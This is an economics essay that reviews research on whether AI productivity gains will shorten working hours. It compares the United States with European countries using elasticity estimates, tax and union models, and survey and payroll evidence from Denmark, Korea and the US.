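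Gethin and Saez may be right about the numbers, but their conclusion that policy matters and income doesn't is harder to accept. Poor countries can't afford to keep most 17-year-olds in school or pay pensions to most 70-year-olds. If higher income leads voters to demand pensions, and pensions lead people to retire, then controlling for pensions hides part of the effect of income. The same problem arose with taxes and working-time rules. But people in countries with similar incomes work very different hours, which supports Gethin and Saez's view that policy matters. Income alone can't determine how much people work.

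Andreescu and colleagues estimate an elasticity of hours of about −0.15 over two centuries. They call it a "political" elasticity because they think workers needed unions, parties and laws to turn higher productivity into shorter hours. Hours fell fastest between 1860 and 1980, when the labor movement was strongest, and fell further in Europe than in the United States. Since 1980 the elasticity has been closer to −0.1. They acknowledge that the decline may also have slowed because an extra hour off is worth less to someone who works 40 hours a week than to someone who works 60.

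### Free time and work at home

People may have gained free time even where hours of paid work held steady, because work at home has changed too. Andreescu and colleagues compiled time diaries kept by people aged 15 to 64, with and without jobs. In the table, paid work includes unpaid help on a family farm or in a family business.

| Hours per week | Paid work | Work at home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
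| European women, 1960–80 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 59.9 |
| European women, 2000–25 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 50.7 |
| European men, 1960–80 | 33.3 | 12.9 | 46.3 |
| European men, 2000–25 | 27.3 | 16.5 | 43.9 |
| North American and Oceanian women, 1960–80 | 16.5 | 38.9 | 55.4 |
| North American and Oceanian women, 2000–25 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 52.0 |
| North American and Oceanian men, 1960–80 | 35.4 | 14.2 | 49.6 |
| North American and Oceanian men, 2000–25 | 29.2 | 16.9 | 46.1 |

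In both regions, women's paid hours rose by about as much as men's fell, much as Gethin and Saez describe. But women's work at home fell by much more than men's rose. Averaged across men and women, total work fell by about six hours a week in Europe and three and a half in North America and Oceania. Few European countries collected time diaries before 1980, so the early European figures are the least reliable. They also don't show the fall in paid hours that official statistics record for Europe.

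### How much productivity growth becomes time off

In an essay in Behavioral Scientist, Juliet Schor estimates that the United States has taken less than 8 percent of its productivity growth since 1973 as shorter hours rather than higher income. She estimates that Western European countries have generally taken three to four times that share.

She presents these shares as her own calculation, and the result depends on the method. One natural method is to divide the fall in hours by the rise in output per hour, both in log points. The table below does this for 1985 to 2024, using OECD figures for hours per worker and Andreescu and colleagues' productivity growth rates since 1990, which are 1.6 percent a year for North America and Oceania and 1.4 percent for Europe.

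| | Fall in hours per worker (log points) | Rise in output per hour (log points) | Share taken as time off |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7 | 62 | 8% |
| Germany | 22 | 54 | 41% |
| France | 10 | 54 | 19% |
| Italy | 8 | 54 | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 54 | 12% |
| Average of the four European countries | 12 | 54 | 22% |

The American share is 7.6 percent before rounding, and the European average is about three times as high, so this method produces figures close to Schor's. It also shows how much the European average depends on Germany.

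But hours per worker can fall even when nobody has gained time off. If a man works 40 hours a week and his wife takes a 20-hour job, hours per worker fall from 40 to 30, while the couple's paid work rises from 40 hours to 60. Measuring hours per person avoids this problem. By Blanchard's figures for 1970 to 2000, France took 31 percent of its productivity growth as fewer hours per working-age person. The United States took none, because American hours rose. Schor's contrast between the two sides of the Atlantic therefore still holds on this measure, but her American figure doesn't.

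The much larger shares that Andreescu and colleagues report are not comparable with hers. Worldwide, output per hour is about 24 times what it was in 1800, and hours have fallen by 38 percent. Output is 38 percent lower than it would be if people still worked 1800 hours, and Andreescu and colleagues treat that 38 percent as the share of productivity gains that people took as leisure. Measured in log points, the share is only about 15 percent. By their method, the share was 41 percent between 1860 and 1980 and minus 8 percent since then, because people worldwide now work slightly more than they did in 1980.

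### Cheaper entertainment

Entertainment has also become cheaper, which lowers the cost of time off. Suppose someone takes home $20 an hour and spends $5 on entertainment for each hour off. An extra hour off costs $25, counting the lost pay. If the entertainment falls to $1, the hour off costs $21. Cheaper entertainment makes people richer, as a raise does, but it makes time off less expensive instead of more, so both effects reduce hours.

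Kopytov and two coauthors have studied the falling price of leisure goods as a cause of the long decline in working hours. Aguiar and three coauthors make a related argument that young American men work less partly because video games and other computer entertainment have improved. The 2019 and 2022 models of Bick and colleagues leave out the price of leisure goods. Part of what they count as an income effect could therefore come from cheaper entertainment, since people in rich countries have both higher wages and more ways to spend their free time.

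Data from a single country can't easily separate the effect of rising wages from that of cheaper entertainment, because both happened at the same time. Comparing rich countries helps more. Cheap entertainment may help explain why hours fell over the long run, but it is a poor explanation for why French hours fell after 1970 while American hours rose, because people in both countries can buy much the same televisions and games.

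## What each explanation predicts if AI raises productivity

Suppose AI raises output per hour and hourly pay by 30 percent over ten years in the United States, Germany and France. That is 2.7 percent a year, slightly faster than the 2.4 percent a year that the economist Dean Baker gives for American productivity growth during the postwar boom, from 1947 to 1973, in *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*. He reports that the US Congressional Budget Office projects growth of 1.5 percent a year for the next decade, or 16 percent in total.

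### Pay rises, and so does everything else

Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues compared poor and rich countries and found an elasticity of −0.10, which implies that hours would fall by 2.6 percent. From the 2024 levels, the working year would shorten by 47 hours in the United States, 39 in France and 34 in Germany, or about one week in each. Birinci and colleagues compared countries with different taxes and found an elasticity of 0.38, which implies that hours per person would rise by about 10 percent. Most of that increase would come from more people having jobs. The American employment rate would rise from 72 to 78 percent, while people with jobs would work only 1.6 percent longer.

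The two elasticities describe different events. A tax cut raises take-home pay but leaves a person's other income alone. When a whole country gets richer, dividends, pensions and benefits usually rise along with pay. The equations in Birinci and colleagues' model show how much this matters. For a single person with a job, leaving aside benefits and the way tax rates climb with income, the elasticities are:

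- Only pay rises: (1 − γs) / (1/ε + γs)
- Only other income rises: −γ(1 − s) / (1/ε + γs)
- Both rise together: (1 − γ) / (1/ε + γs)

In Bick and colleagues' model, γ is 1.23 and ε is 1. With those values, someone whose take-home pay covers two thirds of their spending (s = 2/3) works about 2 percent longer if only their pay rises by 30 percent. If their other income also rises by 30 percent, the same person works about 3 percent less.

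*Reconciling Micro Elasticities with the Macro Decline in Labor Supply* (Karabarbounis, 2026) uses this difference to explain why studies of individuals mostly find small positive elasticities although hours fall as countries get richer. These studies hold other income constant, but in the economy as a whole, capital income grows with wages.

If AI made all incomes grow together, the negative elasticity would therefore be the better guide. Estimates from −0.08 to −0.15 imply that working hours would fall by 2 to 4 percent in ten years. Gethin and Saez find that people aged 20 to 59 work about as much in rich countries as in poor ones, which would imply roughly no change for that age group.

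Not every model of AI assumes such a strong income effect. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) sets γ at 0.6 and ε at 0.5, so someone who lives on wages alone would work 4 percent longer after a 30 percent raise. With γ at 1, their hours wouldn't change, and with no income effect they would work 14 percent longer. Esposito and Zhang conclude that income effects determine whether AI raises or lowers total hours in the long run.

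In their model, a sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, because firms need time to expand and new products take time to develop. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. So hours could fall at first even if people want to work more at the higher wage.

### When the raises are uneven

An average elasticity predicts total hours correctly only if everyone gets the same raise. Suppose half of all hours come from low-paid people with an elasticity of 0.70 and half from high-paid people with an elasticity of 0.06. These figures are invented, but they average 0.38 and fit Birinci and colleagues' finding that people with low wages respond more to wage changes. If everyone gets a 30 percent raise, total hours rise by 11 percent. If the high-paid get 60 percent and the low-paid get nothing, the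 average raise is the same, but total hours rise by only 1 percent. If the low-paid get 60 percent and the high-paid get nothing, total hours rise by 19 percent.

The prediction is more complicated for couples because one partner's raise makes the other richer. The table applies Birinci and colleagues' equations for a jointly taxed couple, with γ = 1.23 and ε = 1. The husband earns twice as much per hour as his wife, and they start out working the same hours.

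| Who gets the 30 percent raise | His hours | Her hours | Their combined hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −2% | −2% | −2% |
| Only he does | +6% | −19% | −6% |
| Only she does | −11% | +16% | +3% |

When only the higher earner in a couple gets a raise, the couple's working time falls about three times as much as when both do. Predicting total hours therefore requires knowing which workers AI makes more valuable and whom they live with. In Birinci and colleagues' model, uneven raises are also why American wage growth slightly reduced hours in the 1980s and 1990s.

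### Taxes, if AI changes them

Taxes can explain why the French work fewer hours than Americans now, but they give no reason to expect French hours to respond differently to growth. The wage doesn't appear in Prescott's formula, so a raise doesn't change hours, whatever the tax rate. If we add an income effect, a 30 percent raise cuts hours by the same percentage in both countries, so French workers would still work 17 percent fewer hours a year than Americans.

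AI could change this by changing tax rates. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how automation would affect government budgets in the European Union. Governments there tax labor income at about 37 percent and capital income at about 20 percent, so when income shifts from workers to owners of capital, revenue grows more slowly than the economy. In the paper's main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but wages by only 2.8 percent.

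The effect on the deficit depends on how much governments expand services such as health care and education, which people want more of as they get richer. If public services keep up with demand, the deficit widens by 0.87 percent of value added, a measure of total output. If governments freeze services at today's quantity, it narrows by 1.54 percent. Bastani and colleagues assume that total working hours stay the same. Using the elasticity of 0.38, we can roughly estimate how hours would change if governments used labor taxes to return the deficit to its original level.

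| What governments do | Change in deficit (% of value added) | Labor tax rate that offsets it | Change in hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand services with demand | +0.87 | 39% | −1% |
| Freeze services | −1.54 | 34% | +2% |
| Either, if foreigners own all the new capital | +2.9 | 43% | −4% |

In the first case, the higher tax takes almost all of the 2.8 percent raise. The last case assumes that governments tax capital income where the owner lives, which matters for Europe because firms outside the EU may own much of the AI that takes over European tasks. If countries instead tax that income where the machines operate, the deficit widens by only 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

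Governments could avoid raising taxes by letting pensions and other cash benefits lag behind the economy. If benefits rise only with wages, spending on them falls by 1.5 percent of value added in the main scenario, more than enough to cover the wider deficit. Letting benefits lag would also make work pay better compared with not working.

### Benefits and low-paid jobs

A general raise makes a job more attractive only if benefits rise more slowly than pay. The table uses Birinci and colleagues' formula for American benefits, starting from the $19,000 a year that single people without jobs received on average. The last column shows how much better off a person is with the job than without it, before tax.

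| | Pay | Benefits kept | Gain from having the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $20,000 | $5,200 | $6,200 |
| Pay up 30 percent, benefits unchanged | $26,000 | $3,500 | $10,500 |
| Pay and benefits up 30 percent | $26,000 | $6,800 | $8,100 |
| Pay down 20 percent, benefits unchanged | $16,000 | $6,700 | $3,700 |

If AI replaces some low-paid workers and pushes down the pay of the rest, a 20 percent pay cut would remove 40 percent of their gain from working. At Birinci and colleagues' average employment elasticity of 0.32, a 20 percent pay cut for the lowest-paid quarter of workers would reduce their employment by about 7 percent and total employment by almost 2 percent. Low-paid people probably respond more than average. But studies of people who gained or lost Medicaid found much smaller responses than this model implies, so the loss in total employment could be smaller than 2 percent.

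The same mechanism would work differently in France. The legal minimum wage limits how far pay can fall, so employers might cut low-paid jobs instead of wages. French people also keep their health coverage whether or not they work, so they lose only cash benefits when they take a job. Employment could fall in both countries, but in France more of the people without jobs would want one at the going wage.

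### Agreements that turn pay into time off

Unions and governments could decide to take part of the gain as shorter hours. A simple way to estimate how much is to assume that each country divides the next 30 percent of productivity growth between income and shorter hours as it did from 1985 to 2024.

| | Share of past growth taken as time off | Hours per worker, 2024 | Hours per worker after the raise |
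|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8% | 1,796 | about 1,760 |
| Germany | 41% | 1,331 | about 1,200 |
| France | 19% | 1,491 | about 1,420 |

On this projection, the gap between American and German workers would widen by 100 hours a year. But the past shares reflect everything that changed hours, including the growth of part-time work, so they overstate the effect of collective agreements. German agreements also cover far fewer employees than they used to, so France, where agreements still cover nearly all employees, may now be better able to shorten hours for everyone.

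Alesina and colleagues' own model of unions, however, predicts that a 30 percent rise in productivity in every industry would lengthen hours by 19 percent, with or without unions, under the parameters used earlier. Unions affect the result only when the gains are uneven. If productivity rises by 60 percent in half of the industries and not at all in the others, hours rise by 23 percent without unions and 18 percent with them. Nothing in the history of rich countries suggests that hours would rise this much, so the model is a poor guide to the effect of productivity gains across the whole economy. It is more useful for showing how unions respond when some industries do much better than others.

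Collective agreements can also spread a cut in hours across all workers instead of laying some of them off. Suppose AI lets an insurance company handle its claims with 20 percent fewer hours. A typical American firm could lay off a fifth of the department, while a German firm with a 38.5-hour week could keep everyone and cut the week to about 31 hours. Weekly pay would stay the same if hourly pay rose by 25 percent. Total hours would fall equally in both cases, so the prediction is only about how the remaining work is divided, and it holds only while the company's workload stays fixed.

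### Tastes and status

If Europeans value time off more than Americans do, they start from shorter hours, and the raise then changes hours by the same percentage everywhere. The gap would widen only if Europeans' desire for time off also grew faster with income. Blanchard's explanation of the past requires hours to fall by about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in productivity, even after taxes account for a third of the change. At that rate, a 30 percent raise would shorten the French working year by about 15 percent, or almost 220 hours. American hours would fall by the same percentage unless Americans respond differently.

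Explanations based on inequality predict longer hours if AI makes the rich much richer. In the earlier example, a worker who earns $20 an hour and partly copies the spending of the rich works 43 hours a week. If the worker's pay and the spending of the rich both rise by 30 percent, the worker's hours stay the same. If the rich double their spending while the worker's pay rises by 30 percent, the week lengthens to 45 hours. The promotion explanation also predicts longer hours. Both effects should be smaller in countries where unions and taxes limit pay differences.

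### When one move leads to another

Coordination makes a change in hours larger once it has begun, but it doesn't predict whether hours will rise or fall. If new agreements gave half of German workers a 5 percent shorter year, the direct cut would average 2.5 percent across all workers. Total hours would fall by 3 percent with the multiplier of about 1.2 that studies of couples suggest, and by 5 percent with Alesina and colleagues' upper limit of 2. We can't apply a multiplier to the fall of 2.6 percent, or to other estimates from whole countries.

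Competition between employers may also prevent the first move toward shorter hours. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) models a market in which each firm uses a productivity gain either to produce more or to shorten hours. A firm that shortens hours alone loses customers to the others. Dasdan proves that if this loss is large enough for every firm, all of them expand output, although firms and workers would all be better off if none did. The model assumes that total sales revenue and workers' pay are fixed. More output therefore means lower prices, which benefit customers, and the result for firms and workers leaves out that benefit. It is still a reason to expect shorter hours to come through laws or industry-wide agreements rather than one firm at a time.

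Some employees can work less without asking anyone. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) argues that salaried workers with fixed output targets may keep the time AI saves them as leisure, and attributes this to the income effect. A simpler explanation is that extra hours earn these workers nothing once they have met the target. The free time lasts only until the employer raises the target.

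### If the gains go to owners of capital

So far pay has risen as fast as productivity, but workers' share of national income could fall. In Bastani and colleagues' larger scenario, machines take over 10 more percentage points of private-sector tasks and 5 more of public-sector tasks. Output grows by 28 percent, but their wage equation implies that pay rises by only about 6 percent, so workers' share falls from 52 to about 43 percent.

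The United States and Europe would enter such a period from different positions. *Understanding the Transatlantic divide in labor income shares* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues, 2026) finds that the American labor share fell sharply after 2000, while the European share fell in the 1980s and 1990s and then stabilized.

An extreme case shows what this does to hours. A country produces $100 per person, of which $60 is wages and $40 is income from capital. Output then rises to $130 while wages stay at $60. An hour of work pays the same as before, so there is no substitution effect. The only effect on hours comes from the extra $30 of capital income, and it depends on who receives it.

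The American lottery winners discussed earlier earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, while Esposito and Zhang cite a Swedish study that found a fall of about 10 cents. The table below applies both estimates to the extra $30. It assumes that the owners also earned average wages and that they stop working if the estimate implies a cut larger than their pay.

| Who receives the extra income | Change in hours at 10 cents per dollar | Change in hours at 50 cents per dollar |
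|---|---|---|
| Owners abroad | 0% | 0% |
| One resident in ten | −5% | −10% |
| Everyone equally | −5% | −25% |

With the American estimate, hours fall most when everyone shares the income, because many people can then afford more time off. Bick and colleagues' values for γ and ε give a fall of 19 percent in that case. These figures are probably somewhat too large for a whole economy, because if everyone works less, machines and buildings are also used less, and there is less extra income to share.

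If a government uses taxes to redistribute the gains from AI, hours could fall further, because the taxes also reduce the reward for work. Paying the money only to people without jobs would discourage work the most. If nothing is redistributed, people who live on wages have no reason to work less. If their pay falls, the income effect makes those who keep their jobs work slightly longer.

The same technology could increase free time a lot in one country and hardly at all in another. Productivity growth gives workers more time off only if they also receive higher wages or a share of the capital income.

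### Forty percent unemployment or a three-day week

In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok compares a future in which AI causes 40 percent unemployment with one in which it brings a three-day week. Total hours are roughly the same in both, because 60 percent of people working five days do as many hours as everyone working three. The difference is how people share the work, and Tabarrok thinks governments have more control over that than over what AI does to total hours. He suggests an "AI dividend" in the form of new public holidays.

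Tabarrok notes that annual hours per American worker have fallen by about 40 percent since 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. Americans used to spend about 30 percent of their lives working and now spend about 10 percent. This precedent is encouraging about falling hours, but it is weaker evidence about a rapid fall, because this one took a century and a half. The same fall within ten years would be about fifteen times as fast.

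Baker (2026) makes a similar argument in more detail in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*. He starts from 150 million Americans working 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. If AI raised productivity by a third, he writes, they could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, or 1,200 each, which would allow a 30-hour week with 12 weeks of vacation. His arithmetic is wrong, because a third more output per hour cuts the hours needed by a quarter, to about 202 billion, or 1,350 each. Cutting them to 180 billion would take a 50 percent gain. Baker's point still holds with the corrected figure, because 1,350 hours is about what Germans work now.

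In both arguments, the amount of work is fixed. Baker's example turns the whole productivity gain into time off, but the United States has taken only about 8 percent of its gains that way since 1985. If people spend their higher incomes on more goods and services, there is more work to do, and neither mass unemployment nor a very short week has to follow. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, notes that fast growth after the war brought higher wages and living standards without mass unemployment. American hours showed no net fall in those decades, so the postwar boom is a precedent for avoiding mass unemployment but not for a shorter week.

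If demand for work fell sharply, whether a country got unemployment or shorter hours would depend partly on whether workers could replace each other. If AI did a fifth of every job, a four-day week could share out the remaining work. If it did all of some jobs and none of others, shorter hours for nurses wouldn't create jobs that former translators could take without retraining.

At the $8,000 a year used earlier, health insurance costs an American employer $4.44 an hour for someone who works 1,800 hours a year, but $7.41 for someone on a three-day week. This gives employers a reason to lay off two of five workers rather than put all five on three-day weeks. Employers have less reason to lay people off in countries where insurance doesn't come with the job, and collective agreements or legal limits can stop them. The same fall in demand is therefore more likely to cause unemployment in the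 United States than in Germany or France.

The most common objection to both Tabarrok and Baker is that a shorter week would cut workers' pay. Futurism quotes Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, who expects a four-day week to come with four days' pay. Whether that hurts workers depends on hourly pay. After a 30 percent raise, four days would pay 4 percent more than five days now, while three days would pay 22 percent less. Keeping today's weekly pay with a three-day week would require a 67 percent raise, or almost twenty years of growth at 2.7 percent. If AI's gains go to owners instead of workers, Reich is right, and people will either accept lower incomes or look for second jobs.

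Business practice is another obstacle. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg 2026), executives describe filling the hours AI saves with more work instead of sending people home. That fits Dasdan's argument, although the practice isn't bad for employees if their pay rises with output. Employers therefore probably won't shorten the week voluntarily. Baker proposes doing it by law, through guaranteed vacation and overtime pay that starts at fewer hours.

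### Predictions by explanation and type of country

The table lists the predictions. "Calculated" marks results worked out above from published estimates, and "published" marks those that appear in the cited work. Percentages are changes in hours per person unless the row refers to workers. They can't be added up because several explanations count the same change.

| Explanation | Low taxes, weak agreements (United States) | High taxes, strong agreements or hours laws (Germany, France) | Basis |
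|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise 30% | −2.6% | −2.6% | Calculated, Bick and colleagues' elasticity |
| Only pay rises 30% | +10% | +10% | Calculated, Birinci and colleagues' elasticity |
| Taxes stay the same | Same change as elsewhere | Gap with the United States stays the same | Calculated, Prescott's formula |
| Taxes adjust to automation | No estimate | −4% to +2% across the EU, for a smaller shock | Deficits published by Bastani and colleagues, hours calculated |
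| Low pay falls 20% while benefits don't | Up to 2% fewer people in work, or more if the low-paid respond strongly | Fewer low-paid jobs, size unknown | Calculated, Birinci and colleagues' elasticity |
| Past split between pay and time off continues | −2% per worker | Germany −10%, France −5% per worker | Calculated, OECD hours |
| Strong European taste for time off | No prediction | About −15% | Calculated, Blanchard's figures |
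| The rich double their spending | +5% per worker | Smaller if pay stays more equal | Calculated, invented example |
| Coordination | Enlarges any first move, up to twofold | Same, but agreements and laws make the first move easier | Upper limit published by Alesina and colleagues, comparison inferred |
| Competition between firms | Firms expand output instead of cutting hours | Same, unless a law or agreement binds all firms | Published by Dasdan, exception inferred |
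| Gains go to capital, few owners | −5% to −10% | About 0% if the owners are abroad | Calculated, lottery studies |
| Gains go to capital, shared equally | −5% to −25% | −5% to −25% | Calculated, lottery studies |
| AI arrives suddenly | −4.6% of paid hours at first, later change depends on income effects | No estimate | Published by Esposito and Zhang |

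## What AI has done to working hours so far

AI already saves its users an hour or two a week, but there is little sign that this has shortened their paid hours. In Denmark, which has the best records, their pay hasn't changed noticeably either. That makes most of the predictions hard to test, because they assume that pay rises. Americans also use AI much more than Europeans do, so any new difference in hours could come from that alone rather than from taxes, unions or tastes.

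### How many people use AI at work

For *Mind the Gap* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues ran the same online survey in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. In each country they surveyed about 5,000 people in mid-2025 and about 3,000 in early 2026, all of whom had worked in the previous week. The respondents came from a commercial panel rather than a random sample, but the American survey they used as a model closely matches government data on employment, hours and earnings.

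The main question was whether people used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, for their job. Some people probably don't count AI built into other products, such as the summaries above search results, so the true figures may be higher.

In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. The average across six European countries was 32 percent, ranging from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in the United Kingdom. American workers spent 5.2 percent of all working hours using AI, about twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

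The gap widened between the two surveys, as the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by 1.1 points or less in Germany, France and Italy. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog reports that American use of AI, the share of working hours that involve it and the time it saves have all risen steadily. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of the workers in most American occupations use AI.

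Surveys of firms also put the United States ahead in using AI to produce goods or services. In early 2025, 7 percent of American firms did so, compared with 4 percent in the European Union. The comparison is less clear when surveys count AI use for any business purpose. By that definition, 20 percent of EU firms used AI, and more than 35 percent did in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. *Mind the Gap* projects 34 percent for the United States on the same definition. But when the US Census Bureau began asking about all business purposes in November 2025, only 17 percent of firms said they used AI. The Census question gives few examples of AI, so it may miss some uses that the European survey lists by name.

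### Why Americans use it more

American workers are more likely to have the kinds of jobs where AI is useful. Bick, Blandin and their coauthors estimated how AI use among American employees varies with education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size, then calculated how much lower it would be if the United States had each European country's mix of workers and firms. On average, the mix accounted for 6.1 percentage points of the 10.9-point gap in AI use between American and European employees. Two thirds of that came from occupation, industry and firm size, and one third from age, education and sex.

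The result varies a lot by country. The mix explains the whole Swedish gap and none of the British one.

Most of the remaining gap is associated with what employers do. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47 percent used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10 percent if not. Bick and colleagues found that encouragement and the mix of workers and firms together accounted for more than 95 percent of the gap in five of the six countries, and 67 percent in the United Kingdom. In the United States, 42 percent of employees had both encouragement and AI tools from their employer, compared with 17 percent in France and 16 percent in Italy.

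This doesn't establish that encouragement causes the difference. Employers probably encourage AI where it is most useful, and people who already use it may be more likely to notice the encouragement.

Encouragement to use AI is also more common in firms that tie pay and promotion to individual performance, and American workers rated their employers highest of the seven countries on this measure. Bell and Freeman argued that Americans work long hours partly because effort brings them larger rewards. If these practices also spread AI, comparing countries can't fully separate the effect of AI adoption on working hours from the effect of institutions.

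### Where the saved time goes

Bick, Blandin and their coauthors asked people who had used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. On average, users spent 3.2 hours a week with AI and saved 1.9 hours, or 5.8 percent of their working time. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving was 2.3 percent of hours in the United States and 1.4 percent in Europe, ranging from 1.0 percent in France to 1.8 percent in the United Kingdom. Most of this difference comes from how many people use AI, since the saving among users ranged only from 4.8 to 6.1 percent.

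These figures are workers' own guesses about how their week would have gone without AI. Bick, Blandin and their coauthors note that the guesses are broadly in line with experiments, in which AI raised productivity by an average of 31 percent on the work studied. But researchers may choose to study the tasks where they expect AI to help most.

A person who saves two hours can produce more, do other tasks, work less intensely or go home earlier. Only going home earlier would show up as shorter working hours.

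The best evidence on paid hours comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 in eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. Of those who used chatbots, 85 percent said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and about 30 percent spent more time on the same task. Fewer than 10 percent took extra breaks or leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

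Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. For example, teachers check whether students used a chatbot for their homework. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot themselves reported extra work because of AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours that employers report to the tax authorities. They compared how hours changed for users and non-users in the same occupation after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By the end of 2024 the difference was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 2 percent on hours or earnings. Users earned 4 to 9 percent more than non-users, but they had already done so before chatbots existed. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on earnings among people who used AI every day or who said it saved them more than an hour a day.

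If Danish users saved 5.8 percent of their time, like users in the other seven countries, then at most about a third of the saved time became shorter paid hours, and most likely none did. Turning all of it into shorter paid hours would have reduced their hours by almost three times the largest change that the Danish estimates allow.

The Danish evidence has some weaknesses. Payroll records probably miss unpaid overtime and slack at work. They also end in December 2024, and AI has become much more capable since then. If AI changed the hours of users and non-users equally, a comparison between them would miss the change. Humlum and Vestergaard think this is unlikely, because the eleven occupations accounted for a steady 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark.

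*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* concludes from a mid-2025 survey in South Korea that workers took the gains from AI mainly as leisure on the job. Workers who had used AI in the previous week reported that it cut their active working time by 3.8 percent. Those who saved more time did not report producing more. Breaks and idle time grew by 1.3 percent of the time users spent at work.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Slack grew by only about a third as much as active time fell, so much of the saving must have gone elsewhere. Time savers didn't produce more than other users, but output could have risen in both groups.

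Danish and Korean workers may use the time they save differently, but the studies' methods probably also explain part of the difference in results. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people directly what they did with the saved time, and few employees like to admit that they take more breaks. In Korea, researchers calculated slack from separate questions about total and active hours.

Some employees had spare time at work long before chatbots. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) describes a 2018 survey of 3,000 employees in eight countries, in which 45 percent believed they could do their job in five hours a day if they weren't interrupted. Yet many of them worked more than 40 hours a week. If people already have hours to spare and can't leave early, saving two more with AI is unlikely to change when they go home.

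There is also some evidence that people use the time AI saves to produce more. If they had used AI to do the same work in fewer hours, output per worker wouldn't have risen. But Bick, Blandin and their coauthors found that in American industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher, output per worker grew 2.9 percentage points more between late 2022 and late 2025, relative to each industry's earlier trend. They found a similar pattern in Europe, but no such pattern there for 2015 to 2019, before the recent advances in AI.

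AI is unlikely to have caused all of this. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026), a summary of the paper, applies the estimate to the American lead in adoption and gets 3.2 points of extra productivity growth relative to Europe. Based on the time workers say AI saves them, the American advantage would be only about 0.9 points. Industries that were growing faster for other reasons may have adopted AI sooner.

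### Longer workdays in exposed jobs

Some workers may be working longer because of AI. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they did in one day. Their data cover 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and exclude the technology industry. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could in principle affect.

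Jiang and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, weekly working time grew by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI than in one at the 25th. Leisure fell by 3.85 hours more. For the whole period from 2004, they measured exposure more broadly, by how closely AI patents match the tasks in each job. People in highly exposed occupations worked 2.25 hours a week longer than people in less exposed ones. The difference was about half as large when Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with its own past.

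Jiang and colleagues offer three reasons why AI might lengthen the workday:

- An hour of work is worth more when AI makes people more productive. The link with hours was stronger for AI that complements a job than for AI in general, and wages were higher in those jobs too.
- Employers can monitor staff more closely. After the move to remote work in 2020, hours rose most in remote-capable jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring.
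- Workers with little bargaining power can't claim the gains as time off. The increase was larger where a few employers dominated local hiring, and where firms faced strong competition and passed the gains on to customers.

The estimated effect of ChatGPT is implausibly large. If 43 percent (the national rate for 2026) of people in the highly exposed occupation used AI and nobody in the less exposed one did, each user would have had to work almost nine hours a week longer to produce a difference of 3.75 hours. The share of users was probably lower in 2023, so each would have had to work even longer. Many of the most exposed jobs are office jobs, and their hours may have changed for other reasons as the pandemic ended. Jiang and colleagues measured exposure rather than use, so they can't check whether the people who worked longer were the ones who used AI.

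The longer-run result is more believable. It held for workers paid by the hour and when Jiang and colleagues controlled for how exposed each job was to robots and offshoring. But it mostly concerns older kinds of AI, and occupations that were becoming busier for other reasons could have attracted more AI patents.

The Danish and American results may be compatible. Unpaid work in the evening would appear in a time diary but probably not in payroll records. Danish workers may also be better able to refuse longer hours, since at least half belong to a union. That would fit the argument about bargaining power, but nobody has run the same test in both countries.

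### Fewer jobs for young workers

Employers can also use AI to get by with fewer people. Hiring less is easier than firing, so we would expect this to affect young workers first.

In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of early-career Americans had fallen sharply since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2026 they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

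Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, where they could also check which employers had adopted AI. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their employment of young people more than other workplaces did, even where the employer had bought its own chatbot and trained its staff. So in Denmark, AI use by individual firms didn't cause the decline.

It might still be related to AI. Employers could stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they have adopted it, and a comparison between adopters and other firms would miss that effect. The American study can't show whether this happened, because it measures how exposed occupations are to AI, not which firms use it.

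Denmark is a useful comparison with the United States because hiring and firing are about as easy in both. It is a poor guide to France or Germany, where stricter job protection gives employers more reason to avoid permanent hires and makes layoffs harder.

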